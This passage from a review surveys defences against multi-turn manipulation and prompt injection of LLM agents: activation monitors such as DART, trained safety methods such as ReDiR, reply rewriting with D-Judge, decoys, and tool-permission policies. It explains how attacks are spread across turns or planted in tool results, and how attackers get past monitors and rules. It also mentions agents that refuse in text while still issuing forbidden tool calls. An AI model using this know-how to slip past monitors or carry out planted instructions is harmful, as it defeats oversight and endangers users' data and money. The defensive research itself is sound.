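Individual harmless turns still vary around zero, and this variation also accumulates. If each turn typically scores 0.2 above or below zero, independently of the others, the sum after twenty turns will typically be about 0.9 from zero (0.2 × √20), which is again larger than 0.6. The second change therefore finds the directions in which harmless transitions vary most and removes those too. If this reduced the typical variation per turn to 0.05, the sum would typically stay within about 0.22 of zero, and the harmful message would stand out.

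Results for Qwen3-8B on ASEval show why DART needs both changes:

| Removed from the safety direction | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 0% |
| The harmless average | 45% | 20% |
| The average and one main direction of variation | 72% | 0% |
| The average and 15 main directions | 78% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues also examined what they had removed. The harmless average mostly reflected how far into the session a segment came. The main directions of variation separated tool results from user messages, and one tool from another. These are ordinary features of tool use, so removing them loses little useful information. They make the adjustment once, before deployment, and it adds no work during a session.

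### Threshold, attribution and reminder

Wang and colleagues set the threshold by running harmless sessions and choosing a value that 10% of them exceed. A developer who wants fewer false alarms can pick a higher value, but will catch fewer attacks.

When the running sum passes the threshold, DART attributes the shift to the segment with the highest score. It adds a reminder to the agent's context before the agent chooses its next action. The reminder quotes the segment and includes instructions for handling it. If the segment is a document or tool result, the agent should treat it as untrusted data. If the user's requests are adding up to something harmful, the agent should refuse both the latest step and the wider task. DART doesn't delete anything or stop the session.

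Suppose the five messages in the payroll example score 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.8 (these numbers are also invented). The sum is 0.5 after the fourth message and 0.9 when the fifth arrives, which crosses the threshold even though the fifth message alone would not. DART would then quote the fifth message in a reminder before the agent could send the email. However, an employee sending the same table to an authorised outside accountant might produce similar scores, unless something in the session showed that the accountant was entitled to it.

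### Tests on six open models

Wang and colleagues tested DART on the same six open models they had given ToolShield's notes. They used two benchmarks. The first was MT-AgentRisk, where every turn advances the attack. The second came from *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026), an automated system for testing agents.

ASEval generates realistic, harmless multi-turn tasks, each with its own files and tools, and then adds an attack. Ma and colleagues used it to build 2,254 test cases for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and remember things between sessions. A judge model reads the full record and decides whether the agent carried out the harmful action. Across 11 models, agents did so in 22.9% of cases with older injection techniques and 47.4% with techniques designed for agents. The sessions that Wang and colleagues took from ASEval have 6.7 segments on average,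 of which about 1.8 contain part of the attack.

On MT-AgentRisk, DART caught every attack on every model it monitored, though its false alarm rate varied by model. On ASEval, it raised no false alarms, but its detection rate varied by model.

| Model | MT-AgentRisk, false alarms | ASEval, attacks caught with the plain direction | ASEval, attacks caught after denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 33% | 78% |
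| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 25% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 7% | 75% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 28% | 40% | 60% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% | 12% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 10% | 78% |

On MT-AgentRisk, the mean false-alarm rate was 12%, and the average attack success rate fell from 84% to 25%, compared with 55% under ToolShield. Agents' refusals of harmless tasks rose from 7% to 15%. On ASEval, attack success fell from 97% to 52%, and refusals of harmless tasks did not increase. These figures come from only 40 harmful and 40 harmless sessions per model on each benchmark, so a model that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

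DART detected every attack on MT-AgentRisk, so in the remaining 25% the agent received the reminder and didn't refuse. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for ASEval, but it can explain only part of the remainder there, because DART missed about a quarter of the attacks. If those succeeded at the usual rate of 97%, they would account for about 24 of the remaining 52 percentage points.

DART adds between 0.14 and 0.56 seconds per monitored step. Wang and colleagues also built a rough copy of the *Speculative Safety Honeypot*, which simulates an agent's possible next actions. Their copy took about 6.7 seconds per step on the same computer. DART's delay is probably longer than necessary, because the test version reads the whole context a second time. A version built into the agent's software could reuse the hidden states the model has already calculated.

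### Does DART detect gradual harm?

The perfect detection rate on MT-AgentRisk is weaker evidence for the running sum than it seems. Wang and colleagues note that many alarms came at the first message, when only one segment could have triggered them. In a side test on four models, they compared a reminder that quoted the highest-scoring segment with one that quoted the top two. The reminders differed in only 2 of 160 attacks, so most alarms probably came at the first message. The plain direction also caught every attack on this benchmark.

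In a well-disguised decomposition attack, the first message should look harmless. DART may be reacting to the wording of the benchmark's attacks, some of which contain giveaways such as suspicious file names, or to a difference in style between the attacks and their paired harmless tasks. An early alarm is useful if the same signs appear in real attacks, but it doesn't show that DART can combine evidence from several small steps.

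ASEval tests the running sum better, because its attacks start later in the session. After denoising, 84% to 87% of DART's alarms on harmful sessions came at or after the first segment that contained an attack. On five of the six models, the highest-scoring segment was part of the attack in 78% to 83% of cases, compared with 22% to 30% by chance. But ASEval's attacks consist of instructions planted among harmless steps, so the benchmark doesn't show whether DART would detect harm that exists only in the combination of steps.

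A controlled test on Qwen3-8B suggests that a direction trained on planted instructions mostly detects instructions where none belong, whether or not they are malicious. Wang and colleagues put different texts where an attacker would plant an instruction. The monitor using this direction flagged all of the malicious instructions, 98% of the harmless instructions, and none of the long harmless passages. This is useful against indirect prompt injection, since a web page should not be giving the agent instructions. It helps less against a malicious user, because users normally give instructions.

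DART is also weak when an agent misuses its tools on its own initiative, for example by sharing a confidential file. In such cases, DART's monitor separated safe from unsafe actions only moderately well with the more capable models, and barely better than chance with the weakest. Wang and colleagues expect it to be similarly weak when a user openly asks for something harmful.

### Refusals and reminders

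Wang and colleagues count every response that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. The user's own task in ASEval is harmless, so the attack counts as a success even when the agent safely ignores the planted instruction and finishes that task. This may help explain why their undefended rate is 97%, while Ma and colleagues, who judged actions and used other models, found 47.4%. A fall in Wang and colleagues' rate means more refusals, some of which may have left an honest user's harmless task undone. Their measure also misses any harm that an agent does before refusing.

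The reminder can make small models more vulnerable to attack. In a test of 15 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of single planted instructions, it raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks on Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%. Wang and colleagues explain that the reminder quotes the attacker's text, and a weak model may follow that text instead of the warning around it. They therefore recommend testing the reminder on known attacks before deployment.

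They also tested two alternatives to the reminder on sessions DART had flagged. Replacing the suspicious segment with a placeholder kept attack success at or below 9% on every model, but agents usually completed fewer tasks than with the reminder. Stopping the agent reduced attack success to zero, but the agent then finished at most 24% of the tasks, compared with 37% to 71% with the reminder. Replacing a segment doesn't work well against a malicious user, because the rest of the conversation still contains the plan.

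DART also needs access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model through an online service can't install it. A developer has to fit a new direction for each model. The settings also differed between the two benchmarks, with 16 directions removed for ASEval and two for MT-AgentRisk, so a new kind of deployment may need its own examples of attacks. The paper contains no test against an attacker who knows about the monitor and tries to keep the score low. This is a serious omission because anyone can download the six models and measure their hidden states.

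### Do unsafe gradients survive a conversation?

GradSafe, an earlier detector for single prompts, looks at the model's gradient. A gradient describes how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect a chosen outcome. GradSafe pairs the user's message with the start of a compliant answer, "Sure", and calculates the gradient for that answer. Unsafe requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the score is the similarity between the new gradient and an average unsafe one:

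S(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe)

A score of 1 means that the two gradients point the same way, and a score of 0 means that they are unrelated.

In September 2026, Sheta and colleagues applied the GradSafe detector to conversations. They used Llama 3.1 8B to compare 537 human-written attacks with two sets of harmless chats. Their main measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless chat, so guessing gives 0.5.

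When the detector read three user messages at a time, its AUC was 0.98 when the harmless chats were machine-written but 0.76 when they were 2,000 real ones. Reading one message at a time raised the AUC on real chats to 0.81. This was the best version, but it caught only 51% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate. On successful Crescendo attacks, the AUC was 0.50 with one message at a time and 0.31 with three, so the attacks often scored lower than ordinary chats. One likely reason is that the detector reads only the user's messages, while in Crescendo much of the harmful content appears in the model's replies.

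The results also varied by model. Reading the whole history was among the worst settings on Llama but the best on Qwen2.5-7B, where no setting scored above 0.59. A developer can't assume that a setting chosen for one model will suit another.

Sheta and colleagues also tried removing directions typical of harmless chats, much as DART does. In a small trial with 120 attacks and 120 harmless chats, this lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.70. They conclude that harmless conversation overlaps with the signal they were trying to keep. DART may have avoided this problem because its harmless examples are tool sessions from the same benchmark, which vary mainly in tools and position. Real users might produce harmless shifts that overlap much more with attacks.

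GradSafe's threshold was set on machine-written chats and was far too low for real ones. DART uses a different signal and may transfer better, but Wang and colleagues have not tested it on real users' sessions, so its false-alarm rate outside its benchmarks is uncertain.

### TRACES and TRACE

TRACES and TRACE are separate works by different teams, although both judge an agent's trajectory from a model's internal representations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, use a second model as an observer. It reads the session, and a small network turns its hidden states into a probability that the session will end up unsafe:

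q_t = P(unsafe | x_1, …, x_t)

Here x_t combines the observer's hidden state at step *t* with a measure of how closely that state matches a set of learned patterns. The network also tracks how these features change from one step to the next. Training needs only one label per session. In safe sessions, training pushes the estimated risk down at every step, while in unsafe ones it gives more weight to later steps, when there is more evidence. Because TRACES reads the observer's hidden states, it could in principle monitor an agent built on a closed model, which DART can't do.

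On ATBench, a set of recorded agent sessions, the version of TRACES based on Llama 3.1 8B classified 85.5% of complete sessions correctly, compared with 82.5% for the best alternative. It did less well as an early warning, raising an alarm before the end in 41.4% of unsafe sessions, and about 76% of its early alarms were correct. Many of the patterns it learned have little to do with manipulation. The pattern most strongly linked to unsafe sessions is an agent receiving irrelevant web pages and carrying on with its analysis. The results are so far better evidence that TRACES recognises sessions going wrong than that it recognises attackers. Li, Li and colleagues tested it only on recordings, so they couldn't measure whether its warnings would prevent harm.

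*TRACE*, by Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), compresses a whole trajectory into 16 lists of numbers. A second component uses these lists as a guide when judging the original trajectory. This is meant to keep it from overlooking a few important steps in a long session. On LongSafety, a benchmark of long conversations, TRACE's safety rate fell from 79% to 76% as the context grew, while the rate for MAGE, a monitor that keeps a running memory like ShadowMem, fell from 78% to 55%. TRACE reads the full trajectory before it decides, so its published results apply more to reviewing a session than to interrupting one.

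Two unrelated methods are also called TRACE: the one described earlier that reasons about a user's intent, and an October 2026 training method for multi-turn safety.

### Changing the state instead of adding a warning

Since agents can ignore a reminder, another option is to change the model's internal state directly. Wang and colleagues pushed Qwen3-14B's hidden state back towards its harmless average. At the best settings, this stopped the harmful action and kept the user's task going in 68% of cases, compared with 52% for a reminder. The same push worked in only about 5% of cases in other layers. It also left no record for a reviewer to inspect.

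Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, train a component to make such a change. Their method, ReDiR, first shows a model the harmful task stated openly, so that it responds safely. A separate encoder then learns to make the model respond the same way when the task is spread over several turns. Before each action, the encoder compresses the session into a short internal signal and feeds it to the model, whose weights stay the same.

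Dai and colleagues report that ReDiR keeps attack success below 8% on MT-AgentRisk and AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, compared with about 20% to 34% for the strongest competing defence. They trained ReDiR on one type of tool, and attack success stayed below 7% on eight types not used in training. Like DART, ReDiR requires access to the model's weights. They assume the attacker can watch the agent's normal responses but cannot alter the defence.

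## Can training or rewriting make the agent's replies safer?

Training can make a model much harder to manipulate, but it protects less well against attacks unlike those in the training data. For agents with tools, the best result comes from ReDiR, which also worked on types of tool not used in its training. In one comparison, rewriting a chatbot's replies to confuse automated attackers cut the attackers' average success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%. Rewriting replies probably does little against a human attacker, and it can't undo a tool call.

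### Training on attack dialogues

In supervised tuning, developers collect multi-turn attacks, write a safe reply for the point where the model should have stopped, and train the model to make that reply more likely. Two collections of such dialogues are SafeMTData (2025), from the developers of an attack called ActorAttack, and XGuard-Train (2025), from the developers of X-Teaming.

Preference training, which RED QUEEN Guard (2024) and MUSE-D (2025) use, needs a good and a bad reply to the same conversation. The usual method, direct preference optimization, minimises

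loss = −log σ(β(g_good − g_bad))

where g is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a reply, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. Both values of g start at zero, so the loss starts at about 0.69 (log 2). It falls as the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared SafeMTData and MUSE-D with their own preference training. They trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. To find out which messages its successful attacks needed, they removed one earlier exchange at a time and sent the final message again. The attack failed in 47.1% of these trials, though some of the failures must be due to chance, because a model's replies vary between runs. Their training pairs cover both the earlier turns that an attack needed and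 the final harmful one, so that the model learns to step in early.

The table shows how often three attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B, a small chat model, after each kind of training. The last column gives the model's score on a test of school mathematics.

| Training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | He and colleagues' attack | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% | 86.5% |
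| SafeMTData | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 81.0% |
| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% | 82.5% |
| He and colleagues' pairs | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 84.5% |

SafeMTData and MUSE-D each worked best against the attack its own developers had designed (MUSE-A, in the case of MUSE-D) and much worse against the new attack. SafeMTData also made the model more vulnerable to some single prompts. The success rate rose from 36.4% to 41.8% for disguised harmful requests and from 3.9% to 9.0% for plain ones.

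There is little sign that intervening early in the conversation helped. When He and colleagues left the earlier turns out of their training data, the average success rate of the three attacks rose from 9.0% to 9.6%.

The training's effect on needless refusals is unclear. He and colleagues argue that their training avoids them, but their evidence is the model's accuracy on mathematics, science and general knowledge tests. Few questions in such tests sound harmful, so a model could score as well as before and still refuse a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose.

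### Training against an attacker that evolves

A fixed set of dialogues goes out of date when attackers change their approach. MTSA (2025) and MAGIC (2026) therefore train the attacker and the defender together. As the defender learns to resist the current attacks, the attacker learns new ones, which the defender then trains on.

The comparison above amounts to one round of this process, because the defender learned from a trained attacker's successes, which cut that attacker's success rate from 87.8% to 9.4%. The main results don't include a second round, in which the attacker would train against the improved defender. Retraining could make a large difference. An attacker that He and colleagues had trained against a different model succeeded 56.0% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 79.7% for one trained against Llama itself. A retrained attacker would therefore probably succeed more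 than 9.4% of the time.

### Why chat training may not protect tools

All of these results concern chat. Dai and colleagues warn that a model may refuse in its text while still issuing a forbidden tool call, and cite a 2026 paper by Cartagena and Teixeira on this problem. Training on written refusals makes the model more likely to write them, but the surrounding software executes the tool call regardless of the accompanying text.

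Chat dialogues also lack much of the evidence an agent needs to consider. In the payroll example, that evidence is in the earlier tool calls. Training on conversations about dangerous chemistry gives a model no practice in connecting a file with an email address.

### Training the agent to stop

ReDiR, the method from August 2026 that gives the agent a compressed signal about the session before each action, trains the agent's actions directly. Dai and colleagues call this trajectory-conditioned action generation. The signal draws on everything the agent can see, including the descriptions of the available tools. Developers prepare the training data and train the system in four steps:

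1. They run the agent on multi-turn attacks and save each session just after the user's last message, before the agent responds. They discard sessions in which the harm has already happened.
2. They state the same harmful task openly, with the same instructions and tools, and collect eight responses from the same model. They keep only responses that are safe and end the task with a valid command.
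3. They check what the model does in the saved session. If it already stops properly, they leave it alone. If it decides to stop but gets the command wrong, they train only on the command. Otherwise they train on the whole safe response.
4. They train the encoder, an adapted version of the model, to turn each session into eight lists of numbers that lead the original model to the safe response.

The encoder minimises

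loss = L_safe + 3 L_benign

L_safe falls as the safe response becomes more likely. L_benign measures how much the lists change the model's behaviour in harmless sessions. Without L_benign, the encoder could lower L_safe by making the agent stop every task.

In the payroll example, step 2 would openly ask the model to send the salary table to an outside contractor. If the model agreed, there would be no safe response to train on. ReDiR can therefore help a model recognise a task it would refuse if it saw the whole plan, but it can't teach the model a rule it doesn't already follow.

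### Results for ReDiR

Dai and colleagues trained ReDiR on 55 file-system tasks from MT-AgentRisk. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the 295 tasks that use other tools. MAGE is the shadow-memory monitor by Wang, Jiang and colleagues.

| Model behind the agent | No defence | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 59.0% | 51.9% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 41.0% | 26.1% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
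| Gemma 4 E4B | 63.4% | 49.2% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

With ReDiR, the agents ended 86% to 98% of these tasks themselves before any harm occurred, so the low success rates don't come from agents that tried to do the harm and failed.

The comparison puts ToolShield at a disadvantage, because it normally writes notes for every tool but here had them only for the file system. ReDiR also had a small advantage, because Dai and colleagues compared possible settings on tasks that included the terminal and the database, two of the supposedly unseen tools. The settings matter a good deal. On 30 harmful tasks, attack success was 43% when training gave extra weight to only the first eight tokens of the safe response, and 0% when it did so for the first 16.

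ReDiR helped much less on AgentDojo, where a third party plants the instructions. Attack success fell from 20.7% to 13.1% with Qwen, from 17.1% to 11.8% with Ministral and from 4.1% to 3.5% with Gemma. The rate of under 8% therefore applies only to MT-AgentRisk. ReDiR probably helped less on AgentDojo because its training examples all had malicious users. MAGE cut attack success on AgentDojo to about 1% or less, but with Qwen it also lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 83.5% to 69.1%. ReDiR raised that share to 88.7%.

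In a separate test of 50 harmless tasks, agents with ReDiR refused none, while MAGE caused refusals in five. With so few tasks, ReDiR's true rate of needless refusals could be as high as about 6%.

Dai and colleagues also tried to weaken ReDiR by adding up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful one. Attacks succeeded on two or three of 30 tasks, however many requests they added. This is encouraging, but the extra requests followed a fixed list, and a real attacker would try something else after a failure.

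### Misleading the attacker's judge

Many automated attacks depend on a judge model that scores each reply by how close it comes to the attacker's goal. If the score goes up, the attacker moves on to the next step; otherwise it rewords the message and tries again. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to make these scores unreliable.

D-Judge is a small language model that rewrites every reply before the user sees it. The rewrite is meant to sound more harmful but contain the same information. In one example, D-Judge turned a general reply about copyright piracy into a set of commands with the same content, and a judge's score for it rose from 3 to 4 out of 5. A second model checks that the original and the rewrite each imply the other. If they don't, D-Judge tries again, up to five times.

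Suppose an attacker's judge would normally score four successive replies 1, 2, 3 and 5. The scores rise, so the attacker keeps going. If D-Judge raises the first score to 4, the next two replies score lower than the first, and the attacker starts to change messages that were working. If D-Judge raises a harmless reply to 5, the attacker may stop because it thinks it has succeeded.

Gong and colleagues trained the rewriter on pairs of replies with the same meaning, first by supervised tuning and then by preference training. The preferred reply in each pair was the one that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated more likely to be unsafe.

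The tests of D-Judge used GPT-4o, 159 harmful requests and five attacks. The table compares D-Judge with Qwen3Guard, which had the lowest average attack success of the ten existing defences tested.

| Attack | No defence | Qwen3Guard | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 54.7% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 54.1% | 6.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 15.1% | 5.0% |
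| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 58.0% | 17.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 40.4% | 8.6% |

To avoid being misled by their own rewrites, Gong and colleagues judged the model's original reply at the end of each attack. However, they had rebuilt all five attacks around the same score-guided procedure, so the attacks depend on the signal that D-Judge disrupts.

An attacker can also partly overcome the defence. When X-Teaming continued after a top score instead of stopping, its success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. In a test with a different scoring scale, switching to a better judge, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, raised its success rate from 6.4% to 34.8%. The rates of 30.8% and 34.8% are still well below those without a defence (73.0% and 65.2%, respectively), but they better indicate how often a determined attacker would succeed than the average of 8.6%.

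D-Judge doesn't help if the attacker perfects the messages on another model first, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge. Such attacks may not work often, since Jain and colleagues found that message sequences that succeeded against one model rarely worked on another.

Rewriting and training also worked better together than separately. On Llama 3 8B, the same five attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time on average without either defence. Circuit Breaker, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful internal states, lowered the rate to 17.0%, and D-Judge alone lowered it to 10.7%. Together they lowered it to 3.0%.

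### What rewriting costs honest users

D-Judge doesn't refuse anything, but its rewriting can make replies worse. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, GPT-4's score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10 with rewriting. This may overstate the damage, because a judge model gives the scores. On a test of following instructions, which needs no judge, GPT-4 did almost equally well with and without rewriting. Rewriting also adds a noticeable delay: a 300-token reply would take about 2.4 seconds to rewrite at the reported speed and an average of 1.5 attempts.

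These tests don't measure the effect of making replies sound harmful. Someone who asks how piracy works may not want to be told to commit it. When people reviewed 100 rewrites, they judged that about 10% of those the automatic check had accepted did not give the same amount of usable information as the original.

### Decoys and delays

Another approach is to waste the attacker's time. *HoneyTrap* (January 2026) proposed luring attackers with deceptive replies. Many of the same researchers developed this idea further in *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), which divides the work among four language models. One scores the risk and slows down suspicious conversations, one writes plausible but useless replies, and one keeps a record of the attack. The fourth uses their output to decide whether to keep watching,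 delay, mislead, refuse or escalate.

The risk score gives less weight to older messages:

S_t = σ(F(x_t) + λF(x_{t−1}) + λ²F(x_{t−2}) + …)

F(x) is the risk of a single message, and λ, a number below 1, sets how quickly old evidence fades. Each message in the tested attacks was a complete attempt at the harmful goal, so the system didn't have to detect harm that built up gradually.

With the decoy defence, multi-turn attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time on GPT-5, 2.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.0% on DeepSeek-V3. The best competing defence on each model, which always worked by telling the model to be careful, had rates of 3.0%, 2.8% and 6.8%. A much simpler method could therefore provide most of the benefit. The decoys mainly added deception, with misleading replies in 30% to 39% of attacks.

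The system also wrongly flagged 9% of harmless inputs. This is more serious than an ordinary refusal, because a user may believe a decoy but would know to look elsewhere after a refusal. Answer quality on GPT-5 fell from 8.43 to 7.82 out of 10.

### Human attackers and tool calls

D-Judge would probably do little to stop a patient human. It keeps the information in each reply, so a person who knows what they are looking for can ignore the tone and check whether the answer is there. Gong and colleagues tested only automated attackers. Decoys might work better against someone who can't tell a useful answer from a useless one, but they would fool an honest beginner just as easily.

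Rewriting is even less useful when the harm comes from a tool call. It changes the reply, and by then the agent may already have deleted the file or sent the money. The attacker can also often check the result directly. In the Instagram takeovers, the attackers needed the reset link to arrive, whatever the assistant said about it.

Rewriting could still slow down an automated attacker such as STING, which judges the agent's replies during the early, harmless-looking phases. A decoy for an agent would also have to fake the result of an action, for example by confirming a payment the agent never made. If the defence mistook an honest user for an attacker, that user would believe a bill had been paid when it hadn't.

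## Can limits on tools contain a manipulated agent?

Limits on tools can block particular actions no matter what anyone tells the agent. For example, software can refuse every payment to an unlisted account. But a rule that checks each call separately lets through an attack made up of permitted calls. Rules that take earlier calls into account can catch these attacks, though the ones with published results also block a good deal of legitimate work. The best-known designs that treat web pages and emails as untrusted also still treat the user as trusted.

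### Rules checked before each call

Tool limits are designed for cases where someone may already have manipulated the model. They follow the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a program should have only the permissions its task requires.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language in which developers write such limits as short rules. One of their examples is for an agent that can move money:

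```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule requires the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. Suppose the user tells the agent to send $100 to Bob, and the model writes a transfer call. AgentSpec intercepts the call before it reaches the bank and checks whether Bob is family. If he is the user's son, the condition is false and the transfer goes ahead, but if he is a new colleague, the agent pauses until the user approves or cancels. Other rules can stop the agent, substitute a different action or make the model re-examine its plan.

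AgentSpec's check takes milliseconds. In tests with hand-written rules, it prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by agents doing physical tasks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the physical tasks, they caught only 71% of the hazards.

Progent has a language model write new rules for every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding permission to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules allow it to send Slack messages only to that name. One email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email,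 so Progent blocks the call.

A separate program checks every change to the rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Any other change needs approval. An attacker who fools the rule-writing model therefore still can't widen the agent's permissions unless the approver agrees.

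On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every request for wider permissions. Attack success was therefore low because the model wrote good rules, and a more careful user might lower it further.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

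CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the agent's structure. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL builds on a pattern by the programmer Simon Willison that divides the work between two language models. One plans the task from the user's request and never reads outside text. The other reads web pages and emails but can't call tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan and treats the second model's answers as data, so a planted instruction can't add a step to the plan.

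Planted text could still change a value inside a planned step, such as the address on an email. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the program checks these labels against a policy. If the user asked the agent to send a report to a colleague and a planted message supplied a stranger's address, the program could block the email because the stranger isn't allowed to read the report.

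*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with little effect on ordinary tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox that can only switch whole services on or off. If such a sandbox permits email, a manipulated agent can send out sensitive data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can allow or block individual emails.

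Progent and CaMeL are both designed on the assumption that the user is trustworthy. Shi and colleagues state this assumption for Progent, and CaMeL's planner works from the user's request. When the user is the manipulator, the system will write rules or a plan for whatever the user requests. In the payroll example, the user asks the agent to send the project folder to a contractor, so a policy based on that request would permit the email.

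*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 60 papers on defence methods and 51 on attack methods, which complicates the earlier comparison of attack and defence research. Part of the reason may be that the search included terms from traditional security, such as isolation and access control, and so found more work like Progent and CaMeL. A defence counted in the survey may still do nothing against a malicious user.

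AgentDojo can't show how serious this gap is. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,899 recorded AgentDojo runs and found exactly one user message in each. The benchmark results for Progent and CaMeL therefore don't show how well either defends against a user who manipulates the agent over several turns.

### Testing rules on multi-turn attacks

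Kekatos and colleagues also replayed STAC's 483 attack chains through a rule-checking program. They used five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. The rules flagged the harmful last step in 71.8% of the chains.

The rules also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. In banking, where legitimate tasks often involve moving money, they flagged 79.2%. The recordings contain almost no approvals, so in practice the rules flagged nearly every action of a risky type. Most of the chains the rules missed ended in an action outside the five types, such as a calendar change.

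The protection from an approval rule also depends on who can give the approval. One of STAC's chains includes a confirmation step before a deletion, and the rule let the deletion through. The attacker in STAC is the user, who could presumably confirm other harmful steps too. Only three of the 483 chains contain the user's permission before the harmful step, so the 71.8% doesn't show how the rules would perform against an attacker who gives permission.

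A more precise rule can draw on what happened earlier in the session. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking sessions with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the honest session, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the transaction history. In the other, the account number appears only in a planted email. The last call alone can't distinguish them, but this rule can:

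transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p)

The diamond means "at some earlier point", so the rule permits a transfer to *p* only if the session has already shown *p* to be a known payee. On the banking tasks, this rule caught 70.0% of successful attacks and flagged 24.0% of harmless runs, while the general payment rule caught 79.2% and flagged 44.0%. The banking tasks included only 25 harmless runs, but the same pattern held in a larger set.

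The first version of the payee rule was easy to evade, and 94% of the attacks it had flagged could get past it. A stricter version accepts a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent itself made. It stopped every evasion tested and caused no extra false alarms.

### Policies over chains of calls

Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, design rules for combinations of tools. They cite a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities appeared only when the agent used several tools.

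Their system gives all data one of four labels, from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted. A separate flag, φ, is 1 if the data must not leave the organisation and 0 otherwise. The session has its own label and flag, which the system updates whenever the agent opens something:

C_s ← max(C_s, C_r)

φ_s ← max(φ_s, φ_r)

Here C_s and φ_s belong to the session, and C_r and φ_r belong to the data the agent has just opened. Because each update takes the higher value, neither C_s nor φ_s can fall during the session. If φ_s is 1 and the agent tries to use a tool that sends data outside, the system blocks the call and ends the session.

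Suppose a company lets its agent read customer records and send email. The records are confidential and must not leave the company.

| Step | Call | Session label afterwards | φ_s afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email a public price list to a customer | Public | 0 | Allowed |
| 2 | Read the customer records | Confidential | 1 | Allowed |
| 3 | Save a summary in an internal file | Confidential | 1 | Allowed |
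| 4 | Email the summary to an outside address | Confidential | 1 | Blocked |

Steps 1 and 4 use the same tool, so a rule based only on the tool's name would treat them alike. Nothing the user says after step 2 can lower the flag. However, the system doesn't check whether the email in step 4 contains customer data, so it would also block an honest message about a lunch booking.

The same method would stop the payroll leak at turn 5 if the payroll file had the right label. If the user came back in a new session, the session's label and flag would reset, and stopping the leak would depend on whether the project folder had inherited the file's label.

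Schneider and colleagues add an earlier check that compares the policies of all the tools a session requests and blocks dangerous combinations before anything runs. Under their published rules, a session that requested both the customer database and email would not start. The checks in the table then matter mainly when a tool meant for public data accesses something more sensitive.

They tried this earlier check on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. The default mode rejected 79.2% of pairs of policies and 95.5% of groups of three, while a looser mode rejected 42.5% and 60.5%. These percentages are shares of possible combinations and don't measure how many attacks the system would stop. In both modes, email could not be used in the same session as a tool under any other policy, which rules out an ordinary office assistant.

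Schneider and colleagues argue that it is better to block too much than too little, because an organisation can correct a policy that is too strict but can't recover leaked data. This is a good argument for sensitive records, but a weaker one for a whole office, where people whose work is blocked have a reason to demand looser labels.

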